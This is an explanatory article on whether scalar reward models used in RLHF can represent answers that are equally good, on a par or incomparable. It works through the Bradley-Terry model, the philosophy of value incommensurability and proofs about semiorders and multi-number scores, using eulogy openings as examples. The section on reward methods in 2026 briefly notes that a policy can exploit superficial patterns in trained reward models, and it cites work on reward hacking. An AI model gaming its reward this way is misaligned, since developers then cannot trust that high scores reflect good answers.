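# Can a reward model that outputs one number represent different answers that are equally good?

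## Reward models, preference data and answers that differ without either being better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a test of success, such as giving advice or drafting a speech. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual kind is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number representing how good the answer is.

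The method became famous with ChatGPT, and developers have since added to it and in places replaced it. It puts every answer to a given prompt on one scale. Answers to an arithmetic problem fit on such a scale well enough. A solemn speech and a funny one may not, because a careful reader can decline to call either better and still deny that they are exactly equally good.

### From comparisons to a score

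Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start from a base model, which can only continue a text, and fine-tune it on example exchanges until it answers questions. They then collect preference data by having the model write two answers to the same prompt and an annotator pick the better one. They ask for a comparison instead of a score out of ten because comparisons are often easier and more reliable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out.

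The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, then train the resulting model on the annotators' choices. In the last stage, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. It writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty usually discourages it from moving far from the reference model, which is the language model as it was at the start of this stage.

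Annotators in this recipe never give a score. They only choose, and the scores come from a formula that links scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 wrote of the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then

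P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. Each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7. The table below shows what the formula gives for three gap sizes. The last two columns show the training loss for one comparison.

| Reward gap | Odds for the higher-scoring answer | Chance that an annotator prefers it | Loss if the annotator does prefer it | Loss if the annotator prefers the other |
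|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. It is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the other and large when it scores much lower, so training widens the gap between scores where annotators agree and keeps it narrow where their choices are split.

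Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, the same as if the scores were 102 and 101. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. The data therefore give no reason to rank a eulogy that scores 4 above a recipe that scores 2, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The next stage of training often uses differences too. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many reinforcement learning algorithms reward an answer by how far its score lies above the average of a batch. When the batch consists of answers to one prompt, the constant cancels out again.

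The formula also follows from a simple account of how annotators choose. Each answer has a fixed underlying score, each reading adds random noise to it, and the annotator picks whichever answer comes out higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies the Gumbel distribution as the noise that yields exactly the Bradley-Terry curve. Under this account, an even split between two answers must mean that their underlying scores are equal. Developers can use the formula without believing that people choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that using the model does not imply that human values are literally scalar, and treats the score as a stand-in for whatever features of the answers the annotators used. The success of reward models is weak evidence about the structure of value, because a scale can predict most choices well and still misdescribe some pairs.

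### Two openings for a eulogy

Suppose a woman asks a language model to write the opening of a eulogy for her grandfather, who drove a city bus, and the model writes two versions.

- **A**, warm and plain: "Grandad drove the number 9 bus for thirty-one years, and most of you here are people who at some point rode on it. He knew your names, and he asked after your mothers."
- **B**, wry and affectionate: "Grandad kept the number 9 bus on time for thirty-one years, and he would want me to point out that this service began six minutes late."

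A has a clumsy phrase in the middle of its first sentence. **A+** is identical except that this phrase reads "and most of you here rode it at some point".

A reader who only wants a good eulogy thinks either opening would work, and after some thought she ranks neither first. She immediately prefers A+ to A, but she still can't choose between A+ and B, because the clumsy phrase wasn't what kept her from choosing A over B. Philosophers call this the small improvement test. One explanation of her answers is that A and B are on a par, which is different from being exactly equal.

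These verdicts are assumed, and many real readers would simply prefer B. If half of readers preferred A and half preferred B, the comparisons would split evenly even though no reader was in the position just described. A reward model that receives only the choices cannot directly distinguish the two situations.

By contrast, two paraphrases of A might differ only in their openings, with one beginning "Grandad drove the number 9 bus for thirty-one years" and the other "For thirty-one years Grandad drove the number 9 bus". They are equal in value because they are nearly the same text. Fixing the clumsy phrase in one makes it clearly better than the other. A gap of zero correctly describes the pair before the fix, and a small positive gap describes it afterward.

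Researchers studying this problem in reward models have mostly used cases between the paraphrases and the eulogies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally valid answers. Viswanathan and colleagues, who hold that most prompts have many equally useful answers, ask for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The correct answers name different people, but each fully meets the prompt's only requirement, so the right gap between their scores is again zero.

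Actual reward models can give equally good answers very different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues report that one popular model, Skywork V1, gave Novak Djokovic (men's singles) a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah (men's doubles) a score of −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 18 means odds of about 66 million to one that an annotator would prefer Djokovic to Farah. This is a failure of a particular model, and better training could in principle fix it, because a pair of numbers can express the correct relation.

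It is less clear what a repair would aim for with A and B. Two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the reward model has to score A higher than B, lower than B or the same. Can any of these represent how A and B compare, given what the reader says about A+?

The reward model's scores also affect the policy during training. Suppose that it gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.6, a gap that predicts only a 60% chance that A is preferred. In a batch that holds just these two, the average is 1.8. A is above the average and B is below it, so the update makes plain openings somewhat more likely and wry ones somewhat less likely, even though the reader didn't ask for either tone. One such update has little effect, but a language model goes through a very large number of them. If the reward model favors the same tone on most prompts where either would do, the policy may learn to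 stop varying its tone. Whether it does, and how fast, is partly an empirical question.

### Where scalar reward models are still in use in 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, only the reward model scored answers. Developers in 2026 can choose among several methods. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sorts the rewards in use into trained reward models, rule-based checks of a final answer, and language models that judge answers by following written instructions. Developers now mostly use rule-based checks for mathematics and code, because a program can compare a result with a known solution or run a test. Rubrics allow a similar approach for open-ended tasks by dividing quality into explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model assesses each criterion and the training system combines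 the results into a scalar reward.

No program can check a eulogy, and recent technical reports on openly released models describe different approaches to such tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has replaced conventional scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it evaluates. The same network generates the answers and judges them. The company's own assessment is that this scoring is highly robust and needs little human annotation.

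*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The developers train it on preference pairs with a loss similar to that of a scalar reward model. *GLM-5* (2026) combines trained reward models with rules and generative judges for tasks that include writing, role-playing and translation. Its developers say that the trained "outcome reward models" provide steady signals and make training efficient, but that the policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. They say generative judges resist such exploitation better but give noisier scores. The term "outcome reward model" doesn't establish whether these models were trained on preferences between two acceptable answers. Lambert notes that researchers use it in several senses, some of which involve training on right and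 wrong answers instead.

It is hard to say how much the most widely used systems still use scalar reward models, because, as Lambert observes, the developers of leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training. Scalar models remain common in published research. Viswanathan and colleagues call reward models, whether explicitly trained or made by prompting a language model, standard practice for tasks that are hard to verify. Malik and colleagues note that developers also use reward models outside the main training loop, both to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, in which they draw several answers from a finished model and keep the one with the highest score.

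Small trained models have also done well in tests. When Malik and colleagues compared more than 100 reward models in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series came first with 84.1 points. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5. That lead may not have lasted, because *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Alibaba's Qwen application team, reports that its rubric-based judge beats strong scalar models on the same benchmark and three others.

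Jia and colleagues object to scalar reward models because such models compress preferences with many dimensions into one opaque score, a concern close to the eulogy problem. Their own system first identifies how two answers differ and writes criteria for those differences. It then compares the answers on each criterion and gives a verdict from −2 to 2, where 0 means they are equal. A developer can inspect every verdict, which is an improvement over a single score. But reinforcement learning still requires one number, so the system compares each answer in a batch with the same reference answer from that batch and takes the weighted average of the verdicts. Suppose B is the reference, and A beats it by one point on warmth but loses by one point on wit. If the criteria have equal weights, A gets 0, the same score as a paraphrase of B that ties with B on both.

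## Equal, on a par, incomparable or disputed: which relation holds

A designer who wants a reward model to treat the two eulogy openings correctly first has to decide how they compare. "Equally good" isn't precise enough for this, because people use it for situations as different as two paraphrases, two careers they can't rank, and two films their friends disagree about.

Any comparison must also be made in some respect, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the covering consideration. Chang notes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that even chalk and cheese are comparable in some respects, since cheese tastes better. The eulogy openings could be compared by how much they would comfort the mourners or by how much the granddaughter likes them, and the ranking might change. Annotators who are told only to "pick the better answer" have to choose a consideration themselves, so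 two of them can seem to disagree when they have answered different questions. From here on, the covering consideration is overall quality as a eulogy for this family.

Even with that fixed, a comparison can end without a winner for six reasons:

- A and B are exactly equal. They have the same overall value, so any improvement to one makes it the better of the two.
- A and B are on a par. Neither is better and they are not exactly equal, but they are still comparable, because a fourth relation holds between them.
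- A and B are incomparable. One can say how they fail to compare (neither is better, and they are not equal), but there is nothing positive to say about how they do compare.
- It is vague which is better. The meaning of "better eulogy" is not sharp enough to settle the pair, much as the meaning of "bald" is not sharp enough to settle some heads.
- One is better, or they are exactly equal, and the reader doesn't know which.
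- Readers disagree. Each has a clear preference, and the preferences conflict.

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in conflicting ways. Chang reserves it for things that share no unit of value. Such things can still be easy to rank. For example, oatmeal may be the better breakfast even if nobody can say by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to any two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. The second sense is the useful one for reward models because it describes the problem without assuming an explanation.

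### The small improvement test

If the reader's three verdicts on the eulogies are right, they rule out the first of the six explanations. The argument has four steps.

1. She compares A with B and judges that neither is better.
2. She compares A+ with A and judges that A+ is better.
3. She compares A+ with B and judges that A+ is not better.
4. Suppose that A and B were exactly equal. Then either could take the other's place in any comparison of quality. Since A+ is better than A, it would also have to be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not exactly equal.

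Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) makes much the same argument and calls the principle behind the last step the Substitutability of Equality. The same reasoning explains why giving each answer one number cannot match all three verdicts if equal scores mean that neither answer is better.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Chang's version adds ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary. This makes the clarinet career better than it was, but it would be odd to conclude that it is now better than the legal career. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra ten dollars would have made the clarinet career the better one. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), quote the general test that Raz drew from such cases in 1986. Two options count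 as incommensurable if neither is better and some third option, real or possible, would be better than only one of them.

This test can exclude exact equality, but it doesn't show which relation holds instead, although Raz treated it as a test for incomparability. It can't confirm equality either. If A+ beats B, as it would if A and B were exactly equal, A and B might still be incommensurable, with A so close to being better that a small repair was enough. To establish equality, a designer would have to try smaller repairs on both A and B, and the two paraphrases of A would pass every such trial.

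### Whether the reader is only unsure

The most serious objection to the test is that the reader may miss a real difference. Suppose eulogies have exact values, and A is worth 50 points, A+ 51 and B 53. The reader can detect a one-point difference between nearly identical texts, but she can't detect a difference of less than five points between texts as unlike as A and B. She will then give the same verdicts as in the test, that A+ beats A and that neither can be ranked against B, even though B is the best of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Forrester (2022), who holds that such options are comparable but that we don't know enough to tell how they compare.

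*Hard Choices* contains two replies. The first concerns comparisons over which the judge has authority. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her right now. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds that neither tastes better. If the improvement might be too small to notice, she can add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than it was. There is no hidden fact about which dessert she finds tastier, so ignorance can't explain her verdict. Chang extends the point to weightier cases, such as whether a patient finds a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headaches more painful.

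Chang's second reply covers cases in which the judge has no such authority. Choosing well requires practical certainty rather than knowledge, and practical certainty means having enough confidence given what is at stake. A person on her way to work can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights without going back to check. Chang argues that she can similarly be sure enough that two options are not equal and that neither is better.

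The dessert case is a good answer to the view that every failure to rank is ignorance, but it applies only partly to the eulogies. The granddaughter has the authority that the first reply requires if she is judging which opening she likes more, but if she is predicting which would comfort a room full of mourners, she could be wrong. The second reply is weaker, because someone who thinks she is unsure will deny that she is entitled to be confident that neither is better. Chang concludes only that ignorance isn't the problem in at least some hard choices, and that we shouldn't assume it is the problem in the rest.

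The objection also arises in ordinary annotation. An annotator who reads two long answers quickly may well have missed something, in which case her tie is weak evidence of how the answers compare. But more information should resolve a tie caused by ignorance. If she learns that the family dreads a gloomy service, or hears both openings read aloud, and then finds one answer better, her earlier tie probably came from missing information. If she still judges them tied after learning everything she can think to ask, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation, though it can't be ruled out.

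### Incomparable, or comparable in a fourth way

If the reader is not just unsure, Raz would say that A and B are incomparable. That follows from the test only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang argues that there is a fourth way, being on a par.

Chang's main argument is the chaining argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that calling them equally creative seems wrong too. We can imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang relies on the principle that when two things are very different, a small change in one respect cannot make them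 incomparable if they were comparable before. Applied to each step back up the line, this principle implies that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between those two, Chang concludes that there must be a fourth.

The same argument applies to the eulogies. If we keep replacing B's joke with a slightly weaker one, the opening eventually becomes a tired pun that would embarrass the family, and A is clearly better than that version of B. If no single weakening can change whether the two eulogies are comparable, A was comparable with B from the start.

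Chang's argument depends on her principle about small changes, and similar principles have led to false conclusions. It sounds just as plausible that losing one hair can't make a man bald, but applying that repeatedly implies that nobody is bald. Chang restricts her principle to changes along one dimension between very different things, which may or may not be enough to avoid this problem. The encyclopedia cites objections from Boot, Elson and Andersson to the argument.

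Derek Parfit reached a similar position in a different way. He imagined a novelist and two poets competing for a prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, and neither the first poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. Even so, the second poet need not be better than the novelist. Parfit described the first poet and the novelist as roughly equal and later spoke of "imprecise" equality. He held that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague. Chang regards parity as a separate relation, not a loose kind of equality, but Parfit's account is so brief that the difference is hard to state precisely.

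Parity and incomparability would be hard to tell apart from a record of choices. In both cases the reader picks no winner, even after a small repair to one of the openings. The distinction matters more for what she may conclude from being unable to rank them. On Chang's view she has successfully compared the openings and found them on a par, whereas on Raz's view the comparison has failed.

### Several permissible rankings

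Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations through the preferences a reasonable person may have. One option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021) develops this into a model in which a comparison depends on all the permissible rankings.

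For the three openings, suppose there are exactly three permissible rankings, from best to worst:

- B, A+, A
- A+, B, A
- A+, A, B

A+ is above A in all three permissible rankings, so it is better. A and B are on a par, and so are A+ and B, because the rankings conflict in each case. This reproduces the result of the small improvement test and explains the fourth relation. The model also allows degrees. A is above B in one ranking and A+ is above B in two, so the repair brought the warm opening closer to being better than B but did not make it better. When nearly all permissible rankings place one option above another, that option is "almost better".

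These are proportions of permissible rankings, meaning rankings that a reasonable person could adopt, whether or not anyone has, so they can differ from vote shares. If 70% of annotators choose B, the share of permissible rankings that put B first may not be 70%, because some annotators may be careless and others may have a common taste that a reasonable person need not share.

The philosophers Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl point out a technical drawback of the definition. If some permissible attitudes favor A over B and all the rest are indifferent between them, then on Rabinowicz's account A is at least as good as B, but B is not at least as good as A. That is normally what it means for A to be better. But preferring A is not rationally required, so on his account A is not better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result, while his critics take it as a reason to reject the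 definition.

### Vagueness

The philosopher John Broome thinks the test has misled people about what they are observing. In his chapter in the volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colors that runs from pure red to a bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples are definitely not, but some colors in between are neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder. Nobody infers from this that there is a fourth relation besides "redder", "less red" and "equally red". The word "redder" is vague, and Broome argues that "better" is vague in the same way.

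He makes this precise with supervaluation, a theory of vagueness. A vague word has many admissible sharpenings, which are ways of making its meaning exact. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. One sharpening of "better eulogy" might give most weight to warmth and another to wit. A+ ranks above A on every sharpening, so it is definitely better than A. B ranks above A+ on some sharpenings and below A on others, so neither comparison with B has a definite answer.

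This closely resembles the model with several permissible rankings, and both could use the same list of orderings, but the conclusions differ. For Rabinowicz, if the permissible rankings conflict, then A is not better than B, B is not better than A, and they are not equal. For Broome, each sharpening makes exactly one of these three relations hold, so it is definitely true that one of them holds, but there is no definite answer as to which. If Broome is right, the first and third verdicts in the test are too strong, because we can say only that A is not definitely better than B, not that it isn't better.

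Broome once used what he called the collapsing principle to argue that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incommensurability. According to the principle, if A is definitely not better than B, and it is unsettled whether B is better than A, then B is definitely better than A. He no longer claims that this always holds, because of a counterexample by Luke Elson. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't care about size beyond whether a country is large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle would then make France definitely better, and so definitely large, which contradicts its being a borderline case. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in common cases, and he now puts more weight on another argument.

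That argument starts from a pair of choices. Suppose the granddaughter has A+ in her draft, replaces it with B on Monday, and replaces B with A on Tuesday. If B is neither better nor worse than either version of the warm opening, each replacement seems acceptable, yet she ends up with a worse text. On the vagueness view, every sharpening ranks either A+ above B or B above A, so at least one replacement was definitely a mistake, even though nothing settles which one. Broome argues that the rival theories have difficulty explaining why she must have gone wrong. This is an advantage for the vagueness view if one shares his intuition that she must have. Someone who thinks she merely had bad luck with two reasonable choices will find the argument less persuasive.

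Chang's reply applies to all theories of this type. If it were only indeterminate which option is better, a person could reasonably choose by an arbitrary ruling, as one might rule that a borderline shade counts as red. She says that settling a hard choice this way leaves out what makes it hard. Many readers would agree about the two careers, but fewer would about the eulogies, where tossing a coin seems sensible.

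### The case that every pair is comparable

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give the most thorough argument against the test in *The case for comparability*. They defend the principle that whenever a comparative word such as "better", "healthier" or "funnier" applies to two things at all, one of them is at least as good (or healthy, or funny) as the other. This would rule out parity and incomparability in the senses above.

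One argument against parity relies on inferences that sound plainly valid, such as the inference from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If two papers could be on a par, this inference would sometimes fail, and ordinary speakers would be wrong to find it obvious.

Another argument from Dorr and colleagues directly challenges the verdicts about the eulogies. It uses the principle that something good is better than something of the same kind that isn't good. Suppose A falls just short of being a good opening and the repair makes A+ a good one. If B is good, it is better than A, contrary to the first verdict in the test. If B isn't good, A+ is better than B, contrary to the third. So the three verdicts can't all be true of an opening on the boundary between good and not good. Defenders of the test could say that incommensurable pairs never straddle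 that boundary, but small repairs are possible at every level of quality, and one of them has to cross it. Dorr and colleagues argue that the same problem returns at "very good", "extremely good" and every other such boundary.

A defender of parity can avoid this objection by denying that a good opening is always better than one that isn't good. This denial is less absurd than it sounds for openings very close to the line between good and not good, but it rejects a claim that most people would accept without thinking.

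If every pair is comparable, the test still needs an explanation, and Dorr and colleagues offer two, the first of which is vagueness. People say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald and isn't not bald either, meaning that he is not definitely one or the other. "Neither opening is better" could likewise mean that neither is definitely better. This is close to Broome's view, although they reject his collapsing principle. Chang had argued that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases and that disagreements about them are more substantive. Dorr and colleagues reply that it is just as hard to say where the good careers begin in a series of improving ones, which is plainly a matter of vagueness, and that the two kinds of difficulty do not feel different.

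Their second explanation is loose talk. When the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, everyone understands that the chair is ignoring small differences, such as one more term of teaching experience. The reader may be speaking this loosely when she compares A with B, then using a finer standard when she compares A with A+. If so, the three verdicts don't contradict each other, because they don't all use the same standard.

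In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use the principle to argue that all agents have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Even if they are right, a designer can't assume that annotators always have a definite ranking to report. If vagueness stops the reader from ranking A and B, she still has no definite answer to give, and a forced choice would record one sharpening of "better" as though it were the only one.

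None of these theories has won general acceptance. The argument from the word "good" seems to be the strongest against parity, and the vagueness view needs the fewest new assumptions, because everyone already accepts that "better" is vague. The reason to resist both is the case that started the debate, in which a person knows everything relevant about the sorbet and the pie and still sincerely denies that either is better. The hiring example matters whichever theory is right, because an annotator who marks a tie is probably speaking as loosely as the committee chair.

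### Disagreement between people

The five explanations so far concern a single reader, but a group can fail the small improvement test even when none of its members does. Suppose that half of a hundred readers clearly prefer A, which has a warm opening, and the other half clearly prefer B, which has a wry one. Nearly everyone prefers A+, which repairs one clumsy phrase in A, to A itself. But that repair would change few minds among those who prefer B, so the split might move only from 50–50 between A and B to 52–48 between A+ and B.

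The totals alone show two openings that seem level and an improvement that hardly changes the result. Parity produces the same pattern, but here every reader has a clear preference. To tell the cases apart, a designer has to give all three comparisons to the same person, preferably more than once. A reader with a clear preference will pick the same winner each time.

### Exactly equal does not mean the same

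Even if two answers are exactly equal, producing only one of them may lose something. Nothing is lost by choosing one of two ten-dollar bills, because either can buy whatever the other can.

Another reader might, unlike the one above, trade warmth against wit at a definite rate and find A and B exactly equal, so that any improvement to either would settle his choice. He chooses A, and at the service he regrets that the joke about the late start went untold. His regret is reasonable because, although he got as much value as he could have, he gave up a particular good that A does not contain. He could have felt the same if A had been slightly better, since choosing the better option does not supply what was good about the other. Philosophers including Michael Stocker and Thomas Hurka have debated whether such regret requires more than one basic kind of value.

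Regret is not evidence that two answers are on a par, because people can feel it when the answers are exactly equal and even when they have correctly chosen the better one. It does matter for interpreting a reward gap of zero, which can correctly describe how the answers compare in overall value without recording what each offers that the other lacks.

### Observations that separate the relations

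A designer can tell some of these relations apart by asking the same reader more questions. Choices alone will not distinguish parity, incomparability and vagueness, because a reader would behave in nearly the same way under all three, so the entries for those three are based on the arguments above.

| Relation between A and B | One reader on A and B | The same reader on A+ and B | What would help to tell it apart |
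|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | No winner | A+ wins, however small the repair | Repairing B instead makes B win |
| On a par | No winner | No winner after a small repair | The verdict survives more time and information, and she regards the comparison as a success |
| Incomparable | No winner | No winner after a small repair | She rejects the overall comparison itself; her choices match those for parity |
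| Vague which is better | No definite winner | No definite winner after a small repair | She accepts an arbitrary ruling, according to Chang; Dorr and colleagues doubt that this separates the cases |
| Unknown to the reader | No winner, or a guess | No winner, or a guess | Facts about the family or a second reading produce a winner |
| Disputed between readers | A clear winner, the same each time | Usually the same side wins again | Other readers are just as clear and name the other opening |

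## What one number per answer can and cannot represent

Suppose that the designer has perfect data, in which one careful reader has judged every pair of openings with all the time and information she wanted, and that the network can learn any scores. Any remaining errors come from using one number per answer, and neither better annotators nor longer training would remove them. Under the usual interpretation, the better answer has the higher score, and equal scores mean that neither answer is better.

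One number per answer is enough if the reader consistently judges, for every pair of answers, either that one is better or that the two are exactly equal. A language model with a limit on answer length can produce only finitely many answers, so the designer could score each one by counting how many others are worse. A better answer gets a higher score than a worse one because its count includes the worse answer and everything below it. Exactly equal answers, such as the two paraphrases of A, are better than the same set of answers and so get the same score.

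This works however complicated the reader's reasons are. She could rank openings by warmth and use wit only to break ties, or she could judge each opening by the weaker of its two qualities. As long as she ends up with a complete ranking, some set of numbers reproduces it. A scalar reward model can therefore represent her preferences even when she cares about several things at once, but not when there is a pair of openings she can't rank.

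### Three openings that no scale fits

With r for the score, as before, the reader's three verdicts on A, B and A+ lead to a contradiction:

1. Neither A nor B is better, so r(A) = r(B).
2. A+ is better than A, so r(A+) > r(A).
3. Putting r(B) in place of r(A) gives r(A+) > r(B), so the scores rank A+ above B, and the reader does not.

The argument uses only the ordering of real numbers, so it holds for a network of any size. The designer can only choose which of her verdicts the model gets wrong. If A scores 0 and A+ scores 1.2, every possible score for B produces at least one ranking that she rejects.

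| Score of B | Rankings that the reader rejects |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | A above B, A+ above B |
| 0 | A+ above B |
| Between 0 and 1.2 | B above A, A+ above B |
| 1.2 | B above A |
| Above 1.2 | B above A, B above A+ |

This matters more when the false gap is larger. B's score must differ from A's or A+'s by at least 0.6, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.6 predicts a 65% preference where the reader has none. That error is mild, and it would be milder for a smaller repair. But many pairs remain incommensurable after larger improvements. Suppose several repairs to the warm opening raise its score by 3 points, which predicts a 95% preference for the last version over the first, and the reader still can't rank B against any version. B's score then differs from the first or last version's by at least 1.5 points, which predicts a preference of at least 82%. In general, the false gap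 is at least half the total score increase from the improvements.

One number per answer still can't represent her choices if she chooses at random whenever she can't rank a pair. She would pick A+ over A nearly every time and A+ over B about half the time, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives those two comparisons the same probability if A and B have the same score.

The proof assumes that her three verdicts are correct. Anyone who believes that every pair of eulogies is comparable will reject at least one of those verdicts, and can then hold that correct scores exist even if nobody can say what they are.

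Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the small improvement test to argue against all machine learning that optimises a single scalar objective, and concludes that human values can't always be represented quantitatively. The proof supports a narrower conclusion, that one number per answer won't work if the number is read in the usual way. A designer could still read the number differently or add a second one.

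### Treating small gaps as no preference

The obvious fix is to treat small differences in score as no preference. If the designer sets a threshold of 1, one opening counts as better than another only if its score is more than 1 point higher.

The repair works if A scores 0, B scores 0.6 and A+ scores 1.2. A+ leads A by 1.2, so it counts as better, while B is only 0.6 from each, so it counts as equally good as either. Duncan Luce introduced such orderings, called semiorders, in 1956 to describe people who have no preference between one option and a second, or between the second and a third, but prefer the third to the first.

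The repair breaks down once B has an improved version too. Let **B+** be the wry opening with a shorter run-up to its joke: "and he would want it noted that this service began six minutes late". The reader prefers B+ to B. She can't rank B+ against A or A+, which is what one would expect of someone who couldn't rank A+ against B. To get the two improvements right, the scores must satisfy

r(A+) − r(A) > 1

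r(B+) − r(B) > 1

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

(r(A+) − r(B)) + (r(B+) − r(A)) > 2

If two numbers add up to more than 2, at least one of them is greater than 1. So either A+ leads B or B+ leads A by more than the threshold, even though the reader ranked neither pair. In the example, B+ would need a score above 1.6 to beat B, which would put it more than 1 above A. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the same argument holds for any value in place of 1.

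A more flexible version gives each answer its own interval, with a low end and a high end. One answer beats another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. This handles some cases that a fixed threshold can't. If A+ clearly improves on A, and A++ clearly improves on A+, then a fixed threshold of 1 puts A++ more than 2 above A. B can't be within 1 of both, so it can't be unranked against all three. With intervals, the designer can give B one wide enough to overlap the other three.

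Intervals still can't represent the four openings. A+ beats A, so the low end of A+ must be above the high end of A. A+ doesn't beat B, so the high end of B must be at least as high as the low end of A+, and therefore above the high end of A. The same reasoning with B+, which beats B but not A, requires the high end of A to be above the high end of B, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call this pattern of two ranked pairs with no ranking between them "2+2". A finite set of options can be represented by intervals exactly when it doesn't contain this pattern.

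This affects one proposal for replacing scalar rewards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of treating human values as preferences, recommends interval-valued utilities as one way to represent pairs that people can't rank. These can't represent the four openings if the designer treats two answers as unranked whenever their intervals overlap. They can if the designer instead ranks one answer above another only when both ends of its interval are higher, because each answer then has two numbers that are compared separately.

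Two such numbers are enough for this case. In the table below, one opening is better than another only if both of its numbers are higher.

| Opening | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| B+ | 2 | 4 |

A+ beats A and B+ beats B, but every warm opening scores higher than every wry one in the first column and lower in the second. You can think of the columns as warmth and wit, though they don't have to measure anything. Each column only ranks all the openings, and one opening is better than another when it ranks higher in both.

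The designer doesn't need a new number for every style. If there were ten styles, with a clear ranking within each and none between them, two numbers per answer would be enough, because the second could rank the styles in the reverse order of the first and keep the order within each style. Other patterns need more than two. Suppose three openings each have one virtue (warmth, wit or vividness), three others each have a different pair of these virtues, and an opening with two virtues beats an opening with one only if it includes that one. Representing those six openings takes three numbers. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), finding how few numbers a set of answers needs is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large set.

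### The way in which an answer is good

Even a correct tie doesn't show whether the answers differ in substance. If A and B are equally good, they should have the same score, but so should two paraphrases of A. Someone who sees only the scores of two tied eulogies can't tell whether they are different eulogies or two wordings of the same one.

Tan and colleagues raise this as an objection to utility functions in general. They write that a utility represents the "mere preferability" of an option but not the reasons behind it, and that a system without those reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

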